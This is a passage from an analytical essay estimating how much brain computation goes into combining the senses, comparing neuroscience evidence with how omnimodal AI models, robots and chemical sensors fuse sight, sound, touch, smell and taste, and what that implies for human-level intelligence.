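Experiments on rodents give this answer some support. *How Senses Work Together* (Teichert and Bolz, 2018) describes recordings from mice in which a sound made neurons in the primary visual cortex less ready to fire. The effect disappeared when researchers cut the connection between the auditory and visual areas. In another experiment, Teichert and Bolz played sounds to mice while showing them a moving bar of light, then removed a small bone from each middle ear so that the mice could barely hear. The visual cortex's response to the bar immediately rose by about 15%, which suggests that hearing had been suppressing it.

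Some of the evidence also comes from humans. Sereno and colleagues describe an experiment in which watching someone else's finger being touched activated the area for the same finger in the viewer's own primary touch cortex. Teichert and Bolz report that after only a few days in a blindfold, people with normal sight use their visual cortex when reading Braille by touch.

Sereno and Huang argue against counting areas as multisensory so loosely. Only a few synapses separate almost any two neurons in the brain, so every area is "multisensory" in some sense, and the term doesn't distinguish one area from another. In monkeys and people, simple sounds and touches hardly change how often neurons in the primary visual cortex fire. They have more effect on voltages too small to make a neuron fire. Brain scans and scalp electrodes pick up these voltage changes, so these methods can make the area look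 more multisensory than its output is. Mice may also be a poor guide to people, because their visual system has fewer stages and its first cortical area is more sensitive to what else is happening.

This is a good argument if the aim is to measure work, because a neuron that sends almost the same signals with or without a sound can't be doing much to combine sound with sight. But a 15% change is not negligible, and small effects could add up over hundreds of millions of neurons.

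In *Multisensory Interplay Reveals Crossmodal Influences on 'Sensory-Specific' Brain Regions*, Driver and Noesselt (2008) also doubt that all areas are multisensory to the same degree, since most respond much more strongly to one sense than to the others. They add that a sudden noise can startle an animal, widen its pupils or make its eyes jump, any of which can change activity in the visual cortex without the brain combining the senses.

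A multisensory effect can also start outside the area where researchers record it. Driver and Noesselt describe an experiment in which cooling parts of the cortex in cats removed the multisensory effects in the superior colliculus, although neurons there still responded to each sense alone. A researcher who counts every affected neuron will overestimate the work done in an area that only receives the result of combining the senses.

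### Why different methods give different counts

Researchers don't agree on a figure, partly because they use different tests for what counts as multisensory. An anatomist may call an area multisensory if fibres reach it from two sensory regions. Someone recording from single neurons looks for cells that respond to two senses. A brain scan can't distinguish such cells from a mixture of purely visual and purely auditory ones, because each point in the scan covers roughly a million neurons.

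Even researchers using the same scanner can disagree about whether a region combines the senses, because they may use different tests. Suppose a region's response is 4 to a sound, 6 to a light and 7 to both. The region fails if the joint response must exceed the sum of the separate ones, 10, but passes if the joint response only has to exceed the larger of the two, 6, or their average, 5. Driver and Noesselt report that researchers have used all three tests. They also note that many neurons that clearly receive input from two senses simply add the inputs, so the strictest test would miss these neurons.

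### Counting neurons

*A comparison of multisensory features of two auditory cortical areas* (Merrikhi, Kok and colleagues, 2022) gives typical proportions of multisensory neurons from earlier recordings. The average was 17.5% in primary sensory areas (range 11% to 34%) and 57.8% in higher sensory areas (range 37% to 86%).

They also recorded neurons in six anaesthetised cats while playing bursts of noise, flashing a screen and vibrating the whiskers and a forepaw. They compared the primary auditory cortex with a nearby higher auditory area, the dorsal zone. A neuron counted as multisensory if it responded to two or three of the senses separately, or if it responded to only one but a second sense changed that response.

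| | Primary auditory cortex | Dorsal zone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 618 | 482 |
| Multisensory | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| Of those, neurons that integrated | 43.5% | 44.6% |
| Integrating neurons as a share of all | about 22% | about 31% |

A neuron counted as integrating only if it responded significantly more or less to a combination than to the most effective single stimulus. More than half of the multisensory neurons didn't meet this criterion. One of these might fire 9 times a second for a noise, 5 for a flash and 9 for both. Merrikhi and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the brain treat a sound and its matching picture as one event, because the neurons respond to the pair just as they do to the sound. The researchers acknowledge that this is speculation. Another possibility is that the flash makes no difference when there is a sound.

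The proportion of multisensory neurons in the primary auditory cortex, 50.2%, is well above the earlier range for primary areas. Part of the reason is that Merrikhi and colleagues also tested touch, which many studies of the auditory cortex leave out. Testing more senses reveals more multisensory neurons, and including touch accounts for almost 7 percentage points. The cats were also unconscious, so the proportions may be different in a cat that is awake and listening for something.

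Presenting a noise and a flash together changed the integrating neurons' responses moderately. When the response increased, it was on average about 28% to 39% above the response to the more effective stimulus alone. The noise alone would have produced most of these neurons' activity, so counting all their computation as multisensory overestimates how much of it goes into combining the senses.

### How taste, smell and touch become flavour

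Flavour is the clearest case of the brain combining several senses into one perception, but it barely appears in these maps. When a person bites into a strawberry, the tongue detects sweetness and sourness. Chewing pushes scented air up behind the palate into the nose, and nerves in the mouth register the fruit's firmness, seeds and temperature. Someone with a blocked nose can still tell that the strawberry is sweet but has trouble identifying the fruit.

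Taste signals travel from the tongue through the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples. The insula is the primary taste cortex, but some of its neurons also respond to texture and temperature, so the brain combines taste and touch there before most flavour processing. Smell signals travel from the olfactory bulb, above the nose, to the olfactory cortex. Both routes lead to the orbitofrontal cortex, where single neurons can respond to both a taste and a smell.

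In their 1994 paper "Gustatory, olfactory, and visual convergence within the primate orbitofrontal cortex", Edmund Rolls and Leslie Baylis measured how common it is for a neuron to respond to more than one sense. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques and found 112 neurons that responded to tastes, smells or sights.

| What the neuron responded to | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|
| Taste only | 34% |
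| Sight only | 21% |
| Smell only | 13% |
| Taste and sight | 13% |
| Taste and smell | 13% |
| Smell and sight | 5% |

So 31% responded to two senses, and about 15 neurons combined taste and smell, which make up most of flavour. Two-thirds of the responsive neurons responded to only one sense, even though the region is known for combining them. Neurons of different kinds often lay close together, so a brain scan could easily have made the whole region look multisensory. The experiment didn't test the texture of food, and doing so would probably have raised the proportion of neurons that responded to more than one sense.

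When people eat a strawberry, its smell seems to come from the mouth, although the receptors that detect it are in the nose. This resembles the ventriloquist effect, except that the feel of the food, rather than the sight of a puppet's moving lips, shifts where the sensation seems to come from. The brain also has to learn which smells go with which tastes. Vanilla has no taste, but people who have often eaten it with sugar describe its smell as sweet.

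Combining these signals needn't take much computation. Suppose that each flavour neuron weighs the signals from 400 kinds of smell receptor, five basic tastes and 95 measures of texture and temperature. One multiplication and one addition for each of these 500 inputs comes to 1,000 FLOP per update. A million such neurons updating ten times a second would use 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, or 1/100,000 of Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>. These numbers are only illustrative, but flavour would take up a noticeable part of the total only if they were far too low.

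### What the brain spends its energy on

The brain runs on about 20 watts, as Zador and colleagues note. If energy use were proportional to surface area, the seven multisensory areas would use about 0.6 watts.

This would be hard to check by measuring how much more energy a person uses when sight and sound arrive together. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that focused thought takes only slightly more energy than rest, because most of the brain's activity goes into maintenance, including regulating the body. A scanner can detect that a region becomes more active when a face accompanies a voice, but not how much of the activity already there helps to combine them.

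Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the cortex's energy use differently, into computation and communication. Computation is roughly what a neuron does with its incoming signals to determine when it fires, and communication is getting signals from one neuron to another. An earlier version of their work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. These figures don't add up to 20 watts, partly because they cover only the cortex and partly because they count the energy in ATP, the molecule that powers cells, whereas the 20 watts is the energy in the glucose that cells use to make ATP.

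The ratio of 35 depends heavily on what counts as computation. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* describes older energy budgets in which neurons use nearly half their energy recovering from the pulses they send and about a third recovering from the signals they receive. If all the energy used to recover from received signals counted as computation, communication would use only about one and a half times as much energy as computation. The review adds that pulses use less energy than these budgets show, while recycling the packets of chemicals that carry signals across synapses may use more.

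If Levy and Calvert are roughly right, combining the senses may take more energy for wiring than for arithmetic. A FLOP/s estimate leaves out the energy used for wiring. A neuron can't compare a voice with a face until signals from both have reached it, often from distant parts of the brain. Merrikhi and colleagues cite a finding that about 38% of the cortical connections into the cat's dorsal zone come from visual or touch areas. But links between the senses are probably a small part of the cortex's wiring overall, since Sereno and colleagues point out that most connections reach less than a millimetre.

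The split also affects Carlsmith's limit method, which gave at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for a perfect computer running on 20 watts. On 0.1 watts, the same calculation gives

7 × 10<sup>21</sup> × 0.1/20 = 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

for the cortex. This is about 30 times lower than Dettmers's estimate for the whole brain, though still far above 10<sup>15</sup>. Like the original limit, it isn't a firm ceiling, and some of what Levy and Calvert call communication may do useful computation on the way.

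### Whole-brain totals already include combining the senses

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s covers the signals arriving at every synapse in the brain, including the synapses that help to detect edges and those that help to combine a touch on the cheek with the sight of an approaching hand. Raising the estimate because combining the senses is complicated would therefore count the same synapses twice.

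The total could still be too low if neurons that combine the senses need more operations per signal than Carlsmith allows. In that case, the fix would be to raise the number of operations per signal, not to add a missing task. The evidence about dendrites gives some reason to suspect that this number is too low, but no reason to think the error is larger for multisensory neurons than for others.

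The estimated share of the brain's computation that goes into combining the senses depends on which count is used. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the whole brain's computation is divided in the same proportions as the cortex's surface area or neurons.

| What counts as combining the senses | Share | Part of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| The seven multisensory areas on the human map | about 3% | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
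| Three times as much, to allow for areas the map missed | about 10% | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Integrating neurons, if all cortex were like higher sensory areas | about 26% | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| All multisensory neurons, on the same assumption | about 58% | 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| All cortex that a second sense affects at all | nearly 100% | just under 10<sup>15</sup> |

The 26% is the average share of neurons in higher areas that are multisensory (57.8%) multiplied by the share of multisensory neurons in the cat's dorsal zone that integrated their inputs (44.6%). It is probably too high for the cortex as a whole, because primary areas have fewer multisensory neurons.

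The strict and loose counts differ by a factor of about 30, far less than the factor of 10,000 covered by Carlsmith's plausible range for the whole brain. The assumption behind the table may matter almost as much as the choice of count. The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so if computation were proportional to the number of neurons, and the rest of the brain did little to combine the senses, every figure in the last column would be about five times lower.

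Even the lowest figure, 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, is far more than the arithmetic of combining the senses seems to require. In the earlier illustration, adding the signals from two populations of neurons took 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s, which is 150,000 times less. Brains may use many more neurons than the task requires, which would explain part of the gap. Part of it must also come from the other work that multisensory areas do. For example, the ventral intraparietal area also tracks where the eyes are pointing and helps to move the head out of the way, and Sereno and Huang report that the same region becomes active when people do mental arithmetic. For each way of counting, the share in the table is therefore better read as an upper limit on the work of combining the senses than as a measurement of it.

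### When combining the senses could change the total

Combining the senses can change an estimate that scales up from a part of the brain that handles only one sense, as Moravec's does from the retina. If the tissue that combines the senses makes up a share *f* of the brain and needs *k* times as much computation per gram as the retina, the true total is

(1 − *f*) + *f* *k*

times his estimate. With *f* at 3% and *k* at 10, this is 0.97 + 0.3 = 1.27, so his 10<sup>14</sup> would become about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

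| Share of the brain (*f*) | Change in the total if *k* is 10 | *k* needed to raise the total tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.27 times | about 300 |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 91 |
| 26% | 3.3 times | about 36 |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 |

On the strict count, combining the senses would have to take about 300 times as much computation per gram as the retina's work for Moravec's total to be wrong by a factor of ten. None of the experiments described here is evidence for a ratio close to that. On the loose count, ten times as much per gram would be enough, but nearly all of the cortex would then be doing the extra work. The error would come from treating the retina as typical of the brain and would have little to do with combining the senses.

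Scaling up from the retina could also make the total too high, if a gram of multisensory tissue needs less computation than a gram of retina, as Moravec suspected of brain tissue in general. On the strict count, this error can't exceed about 3%, even if combining the senses takes no computation.

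## How well machines combine the senses, and at what cost

Computation is easier to count in a machine than in a brain. The best machines to examine are omnimodal models, single AI models that take in text, images, video and sound together. Each is built around a language model, with extra networks that turn sounds and pictures into a form the language model can process.

### From frames and sound to tokens

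A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. An omnimodal model must also convert its non-text inputs into lists of the same kind. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describe how models from Alibaba's Qwen team do this.

The sound starts as 16,000 numbers per second. Every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. An audio encoder then compresses 16 consecutive sets of measurements into one token, so each token covers 160 milliseconds and a second of sound takes just over six tokens. The software also picks still frames from the video, and a vision encoder turns patches of each frame into tokens. Small adapter networks then convert both kinds of token to the format that the language model uses for words.

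The tokens also need an order. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes the method in Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model. The software cuts the recording into short chunks and puts each chunk's picture tokens just before its sound tokens, so things that happened together end up close together in the sequence. Every token also carries its time, and picture tokens carry their vertical and horizontal position in the frame. The model encodes these positions by rotating pairs of numbers in the token, like clock hands, by an angle that grows with the position. When it compares two tokens, the difference between their angles depends on how far apart in time they were.

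The Qwen team found that this worked less well for long videos, so its newer models also insert the time in seconds as ordinary text. Qwen3.8-Omni adds a third encoder for recordings with several channels of sound. It keeps the differences in loudness and timing between channels, which indicate where a sound came from, much as the differences between a listener's ears do.

### How attention relates sounds to pictures

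Attention is the step in which tokens affect one another. In each layer of the model, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To find out how relevant token *j* is to another token, the model multiplies that token's query by *j*'s key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, *s*<sub>j</sub> (after some scaling). It then turns the scores into weights:

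weight on token *j* = exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) / the sum of exp(*s*) over all the tokens compared

The token's new content depends on the average of the other tokens' values, with these weights.

Suppose a model compares a sound token from a loud vowel with three picture tokens, of an open mouth, a closed mouth and a window. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The sound token then contains mostly information about the open mouth, which later layers can use to identify the speaker.

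Like reliability weighting, attention takes a weighted average. But its weights depend on how well the tokens match, and the formula has no term for how precise each sense is. Training could make the weights reflect precision too, since it determines what the queries and keys represent.

In most language models, a token can draw only on tokens before it. Qwen2.5-Omni puts the picture before the sound in each chunk, so the sound can draw on the picture but not the other way around. This may not matter much for answering questions, because the answer comes after both.

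### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, separate networks do almost all the processing for each sense before the machine combines their outputs. In early fusion, one network processes signals from both senses from the start. Ghosh and Butler report that early fusion has improved the accuracy of networks that recognise images and sounds, and made them less sensitive to noise.

In "Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion" (2021), Arsha Nagrani and colleagues gave sound and video separate streams of tokens that could exchange information only through a few shared tokens, starting partway through the network. This classified videos better than letting every token attend to every other, and it took less computation. With 1,000 tokens in each stream, full attention makes 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million comparisons per layer, while two streams with four shared tokens make about 2 million. The restriction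 probably helps because it forces each stream to pass on only what is useful to the other.

Experiments with larger models have since changed the comparison between early and late fusion. In "Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models" (2025), Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on text and pictures to see how performance depends on size, data and design. Their late-fusion models had a separate image encoder, while their early-fusion models fed patches of the picture almost directly into the main network. They found no inherent advantage for late fusion, and early fusion did better in smaller models. They did not test sound, so the result may not apply to models that also process it.

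The Qwen models use late fusion by Shukor's definition because they have separate encoders for sound and pictures, although the two are combined before the language model's first layer. Separate encoders would be a drawback at a noisy party, because the audio encoder compresses the mixture of voices without using the picture. If it discards the details that distinguish two overlapping voices, the language model can't recover them.

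Brains have connections running back from multisensory areas to the areas for single senses, which could help combine the senses. Ghosh and Butler describe a comparison of 128 small networks with different combinations of feedback and other connections. The networks differed in accuracy, learning speed and robustness to disturbances.

### What a second of video costs

Google publishes how many tokens its Gemini models use for video. By default the software takes one frame per second. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens for a frame at the default setting or 280 at high resolution, plus 25 tokens for each second of sound. That makes 95 or 305 tokens per second. An older count, of 258 for the frame and 32 for the sound, makes 290. (Google's *Understand and count tokens* still mixes old and new figures.)

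A language model uses about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. (Many models have more parameters than they use on any one token, and only the active ones count.) Google doesn't publish the size of its models, so suppose that one has 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters. At high resolution, watching video takes

305 × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

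and at the default setting it takes about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The higher figure is 6% of Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain, and also about 6% of the top speed of one H100 chip. In practice the model would need more than one chip, because 10<sup>11</sup> parameters at one byte each take up 100 gigabytes and an H100 usually holds 80.

This leaves out the encoders, any words the model writes, and the comparisons between tokens, where most of the direct mixing of sight and sound takes place. Suppose the model has 100 layers and represents each token with 10,000 numbers, which is about right for 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. Comparing one token with one earlier token then takes about 40,000 FLOP per layer, or 4 × 10<sup>6</sup> across all layers. The table shows the computation at the end of a recording, when each new token is compared with the most earlier tokens.

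| Recording | Tokens so far | FLOP/s, including comparisons | Share spent comparing sounds with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute, default | 5,700 | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4% |
| One minute, high resolution | 18,300 | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4% |
| One hour, default | 342,000 | 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 34% |
| One hour, high resolution | 1.1 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 14% |

For a short clip, comparing sounds with pictures takes a few per cent of the computation. This is about the same as the strictest estimate of the multisensory share of the cortex, but the match is a coincidence. The last column understates the computation spent on combining the senses, because the rest of each layer processes information that attention has already mixed.

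For an hour of video with sound, comparisons between tokens take up most of the computation. Almost all of them are between moments far apart, such as a word in the first minute and a frame in the fiftieth, and a model can skip most of these. In some of its layers, Qwen3.8-Omni keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. In others, a small network picks out the blocks of earlier tokens that look relevant, and attention compares each new token only with those. The Qwen team estimates that an hour of video with sound costs its customers over 93% less to process than with the previous model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. This is a difference in price, not measured FLOP, but a cut that large would be hard to offer without using much less computation.

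Learning to process sound could also weaken a model's other abilities, though the Qwen team's own tests show little sign of this. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 63.3 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 62.5 for Qwen3.8-Flash, which can't process sound. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored slightly lower, at 91.0 to 91.7.

### What one frame a second leaves out

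Models need so little computation only because they skip most of the video. When someone says "b", the lips might close for a tenth of a second. A model that takes one frame per second has about a one in ten chance of catching them closed, and it can't follow a moving mouth. In a film of a clap, it could get the same frames whether the sound was on time or half a second late. Google warns that sampling at this rate may lose detail in fast action.

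Processing more frames requires more computation, but the amount is still feasible. At 25 frames per second and the default resolution, the model would process 25 × 70 + 25 = 1,775 tokens per second. With 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters, that is 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s before counting comparisons between tokens, which is still below an H100's top speed. At high resolution, it would be 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A developer who wanted a model to lip-read could afford this for short clips, though perhaps not for every video customers upload.

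Another solution is to process only the relevant parts of a video in detail. Some Gemini models now have an "agentic" mode that selects which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* adds that the mode can find moments shorter than a second. The mode works well only if the transcript or a coarse first pass indicates where to look, so it would suit the question "When does the glass break?" better than "Did anything odd happen?"

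### Tests that need sight and sound together

Researchers have built several sets of multiple-choice questions that are supposed to require both senses. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) and *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) describe three that developers often use. The last column gives scores for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with only 7 billion parameters.

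| Test | Questions | Material | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense | 3,172 | 1,662 videos, 26 kinds of task | 45.4% |
| Daily-Omni | 1,197 | 684 videos of daily life, in clips of 30 or 60 seconds | 47.5% |
| OmniBench | 1,142 | Still pictures with sound and text | 56.1% |

The same model scored 64.3% and 70.3% on two tests that rely mainly on vision. This suggests that the joint questions are harder for it, though the tests also differ in other ways.

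These scores are a starting point and don't reflect the current standard. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did better than Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2.5-Omni. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in overall audio-visual understanding, and that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash then raised the average score by more than 25% across 29 tests of reasoning and of longer tasks with sound or video. The Qwen results are the developer's own, so independent evaluations could come out lower.

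*AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 omnimodal models on 14 kinds of task, such as pointing out which object in a picture is making a sound. It also included questions about simple stimuli that have almost no meaning and are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The answers depend on things like a change in colour, volume or shape. On the questions of this kind that combine sight and sound, six people scored 90.55 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 16.50.

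Six people is a very small group, and the gap may be much smaller now that Google has released several newer generations of Gemini. But the result is still a good reason to distrust scores on familiar material, because a model that has learned that dogs bark can answer many questions about a video of a dog without comparing the sound with the picture.

### Whether models use both senses

The simplest way to check whether a model combines the senses is to take one away. *Omni2Web* (2026), a test in which models build websites from recordings that contain speech, compares results from a written transcript alone, the silent video with the transcript, and the original video with its sound. Both omnimodal models tested did best with the original video on all three kinds of task. Since the transcript already contained the words, the models must have been getting something else from the sound, perhaps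 its timing.

In a second check on one of the tasks, the researchers shifted the sound so that it no longer matched the picture. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's score fell from 48.39 to 34.66, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 11.65 points, so the models were clearly relating speech to what was on the screen at the time. Still, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus kept 72% of its score. Much of the task apparently doesn't require precisely matching sound to picture, either because the words alone are enough or because the model can work out which part of the screen they refer to.

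Wang and colleagues found that most of the models did better on questions about the picture than on questions about the sound. Some of the questions test whether a model reports a sound because the picture suggests it, or the reverse. For example, a model might report barking in a silent film of a dog.

### Weighting, separating and illusions

A model that favours vision resembles humans, who tend to let sight dominate, but the cause may be different. *Optimality and limitations of audio-visual integration for cognitive systems* (Boyce, Lindsay and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Alais and Burr in which an extremely blurred flash reversed the ventriloquist effect, so that the flash seemed to come from where the sound was. A model that favours vision only because its training contained more pictures than sound would keep favouring vision even when the picture was blurred.

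Small networks trained to combine the senses weight each one by its reliability and judge whether two signals share a source, but an omnimodal model has had no such training. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested how well nine general-purpose models judge lengths, positions, distances and durations from text and pictures with varying amounts of noise. The more capable models often adjusted to the noise roughly as an ideal observer would. But GPT-5 Mini, which was perfect with text alone, did not use the pictures efficiently. A model that is accurate with each source may therefore still combine them poorly. The experiment used written clues instead of sounds, so it is only indirect evidence about hearing.

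Some human illusions can't occur in a model because its input lacks the necessary detail, so avoiding them doesn't mean that it combines the senses better than people do. The McGurk effect requires watching the lips move, but a model that samples one frame per second gets at most a frame or two of the mouth during a syllable. The sound-induced flash illusion requires a flash and two beeps within a fraction of a second, and the model would usually miss the flash. The ventriloquist effect requires sounds with a direction, but Google's software processes the sound as a single channel.

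Qwen3.8-Omni's multichannel encoder would allow a fair test of whether the model weights its senses by reliability. An experimenter could play a tone from one direction while showing a flash in another, ask the model where the tone came from, and repeat the question with the flash increasingly blurred. If the model does weight its senses by reliability, its answers should move away from the flash as the blur increases.

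Boyce and colleagues argue that illusions are a harmful side effect of combining the senses well, and that machines may be prone to them too. They worry about a self-driving car trained in one environment and moved to another, where signals that used to belong together no longer do.

Models have recently become much better at telling one speaker from another, at least by sound. The Qwen team tested this on AliMeeting, a set of recorded meetings in which people sometimes talk over one another. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's errors about who was speaking, or whether anyone was, amounted to 3.4% of the speech, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 88.1% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. When the test also scored the words, counting them as correct only if they were assigned to the right speaker, the error rates were 17.2%, 53.1% and 89.6%, respectively. An improvement this large within one generation probably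 means that the older Qwen model had never learned the task properly, not that it was too small to do it.

Machines can also use faces to help separate voices. In "Looking to Listen at the Cocktail Party" (2018), Ariel Ephrat and colleagues at Google trained a specialised network that takes in the mixed sound and video of the speakers' faces at 25 frames per second, and produces a separate soundtrack for each person. An omnimodal model could do something similar if it got enough frames and combined them with the sound before compressing it.

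### Touch in robots

Omnimodal models have no sense of touch, but some robots do. One common touch sensor uses a tiny camera behind a soft pad to film how the pad deforms when it presses on something. The sensor outputs images, so engineers can process them with much the same networks they use for other images.

In "Beyond Sight" (2025), Joshua Jones, Oier Mees and colleagues added touch and sound to robot-control models that had learned mainly from vision. Because few recordings of touch exist, they used language to connect the new senses to what the models had already learned, for example by training them to describe touch readings in words. Their tasks included picking things out of a shopping bag, where the robot's arm and the bag block the cameras. Their method raised success rates by more than 20% over the alternatives they tried.

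Two other experiments from 2025 show how much the benefit depends on the task. *OmniVTLA* reports that touch raised a two-fingered gripper's success at picking up and placing objects from 75% to 96.9%, and a robotic hand's from about 94% to 100%. *ForceVLA* added a sensor for the forces on the robot's wrist, which raised the average success rate by 23.2 percentage points on tasks such as inserting a plug. The best result on tasks of this kind was about 80%, whereas a person would expect to plug in a lamp nearly every time.

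In 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot that uses cameras and force sensors to push items into crowded fabric bins and take them out. The company said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses; people handle the rest.

Touch doesn't need an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a robot has two fingertip sensors, each producing 30 pictures a second at 70 tokens apiece, and a control model with 3 billion parameters. That comes to

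2 × 30 × 70 × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

or less than 3% of an H100's top speed. The harder requirement is to respond in time. A glass that slips from a gripper falls 10 centimetres in about 0.14 seconds, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus takes about 0.65 seconds to begin a spoken reply to a video. A robot can get around this by letting a small, fast controller tighten the grip while a larger model decides what to do next.

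### Artificial smell and taste

Machines are furthest behind in the chemical senses. In "A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception" (2023), Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues trained a network to predict how a molecule smells from its structure. They tested it on 400 molecules that were not in its training data. A panel of 15 people smelled the same molecules and rated how well various words described them. The network's predictions were closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's ratings were.

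This network doesn't smell anything, because someone has to enter which molecule is present. It also handles only one molecule at a time, while a strawberry's smell is a mixture of many. To smell a strawberry, a machine would need a sensor that detects the mixture in the air, and current sensors respond to far fewer substances than the several hundred kinds of receptor in a human nose do.

Taste sensors do well on narrow tasks. In "Robust chemical analysis with graphene chemosensors and machine learning" (2024), Andrew Pannone and colleagues trained a network to interpret signals from a graphene sensor that responds to chemicals in a liquid. The system could detect watered-down milk and distinguish between similar drinks. Accuracy was about 80% when the researchers chose which features of the signal to use, and over 95% when the network used the raw signal. Such a device recognises the drinks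 it was trained on, which is a much more limited ability than describing how an unfamiliar drink tastes.

An ordinary laptop can perform the 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s used in the earlier illustration for flavour. But nobody could reproduce flavour with it today, because there are no good sensors for the whole mixture and no large collection of recordings to train on.

### What the remaining gaps come from

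Limited computation explains some of the gap in sight and sound, mainly because it limits the frame rate. But more computation doesn't always help. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that write out their reasoning before answering were no better on WorldSense and Daily-Omni than a model of similar size with ordinary training on examples, and one did worse on Daily-Omni. Longer reasoning can't recover details that the encoders discarded.

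The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. The Qwen team trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, over 6,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. But for Qwen3.8-Omni, only about 12% of the tokens in the main training stage came from video with its sound. Text and sound alone made up most of the rest.

*OmniVinci* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing two versions of a model, one trained on video without sound and the other on the same video with sound. Adding sound raised four of five test scores and lowered the fifth, for an average gain of 1.8 points. When the training also included examples that explained how the sound and picture were related, all five scores rose, and the average gain grew to 5 points.

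In another comparison, the model's average score ranged from 47.30 to 50.25 depending on how it represented time. That difference is modest, but it came from changing one component, without a larger model or more data. Letting the picture affect how the model processes sound from the start might bring a bigger improvement, especially when voices overlap. Developers could test this by training two models with the same data, frame rate and amount of computation, one with separate encoders and one without, and comparing how well each follows a single speaker at a noisy party.

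## Whether human-level intelligence depends on combining the senses

Machines' difficulties with combining sight, sound and touch are an obstacle to human-level intelligence only if intelligence depends on combining the senses. People who say that it does may mean any of three things:

- A mind needs sensory input while it works.
- A mind needs sensory input in order to learn, even if it could later think in a dark and silent room.
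- Human-level intelligence means matching everything people can do, including cooking and climbing ladders, and nobody can do those things without senses.

A mind does not seem to need sensory input while it thinks abstractly. A mathematician can work on a proof with closed eyes, and a language model can answer a typed question using only the text it receives. Physical work clearly requires sensory input, since a robot has to find a ladder before it can climb it.

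A subtler version is that people re-create sensations to think. Reading about colour or movement activates visual areas of the brain. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that this activity could be necessary for understanding the words, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant. Studying people who have never seen anything is a good way to test whether it is necessary.

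### What the definition settles

Turing's test requires only a written conversation, so a machine could pass it without eyes or ears. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine with no senses might meet this definition if desk work accounts for more than half of the value, but not if physical work does. Dettmers insists on physical work, and Zador and colleagues want an artificial beaver that builds dams, so by their standards a machine has to combine the senses.

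Under these physical definitions, human-level intelligence does depend on combining the senses, but that tells us little. A machine obviously needs senses to do carpentry, and the definitions don't settle whether it needs them to do mathematics or run a company. Taken literally, requiring every human ability would also exclude many people. Someone born blind can't match paint by eye, but nobody concludes that this person lacks human-level intelligence.

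Part of the dispute is about what "human-level intelligence" means, and people can settle that part by saying which abilities they have in mind. Whether a mind needs senses to learn is a question of fact.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He imagined a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes "yellow" to be a texture (recounted in Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*).

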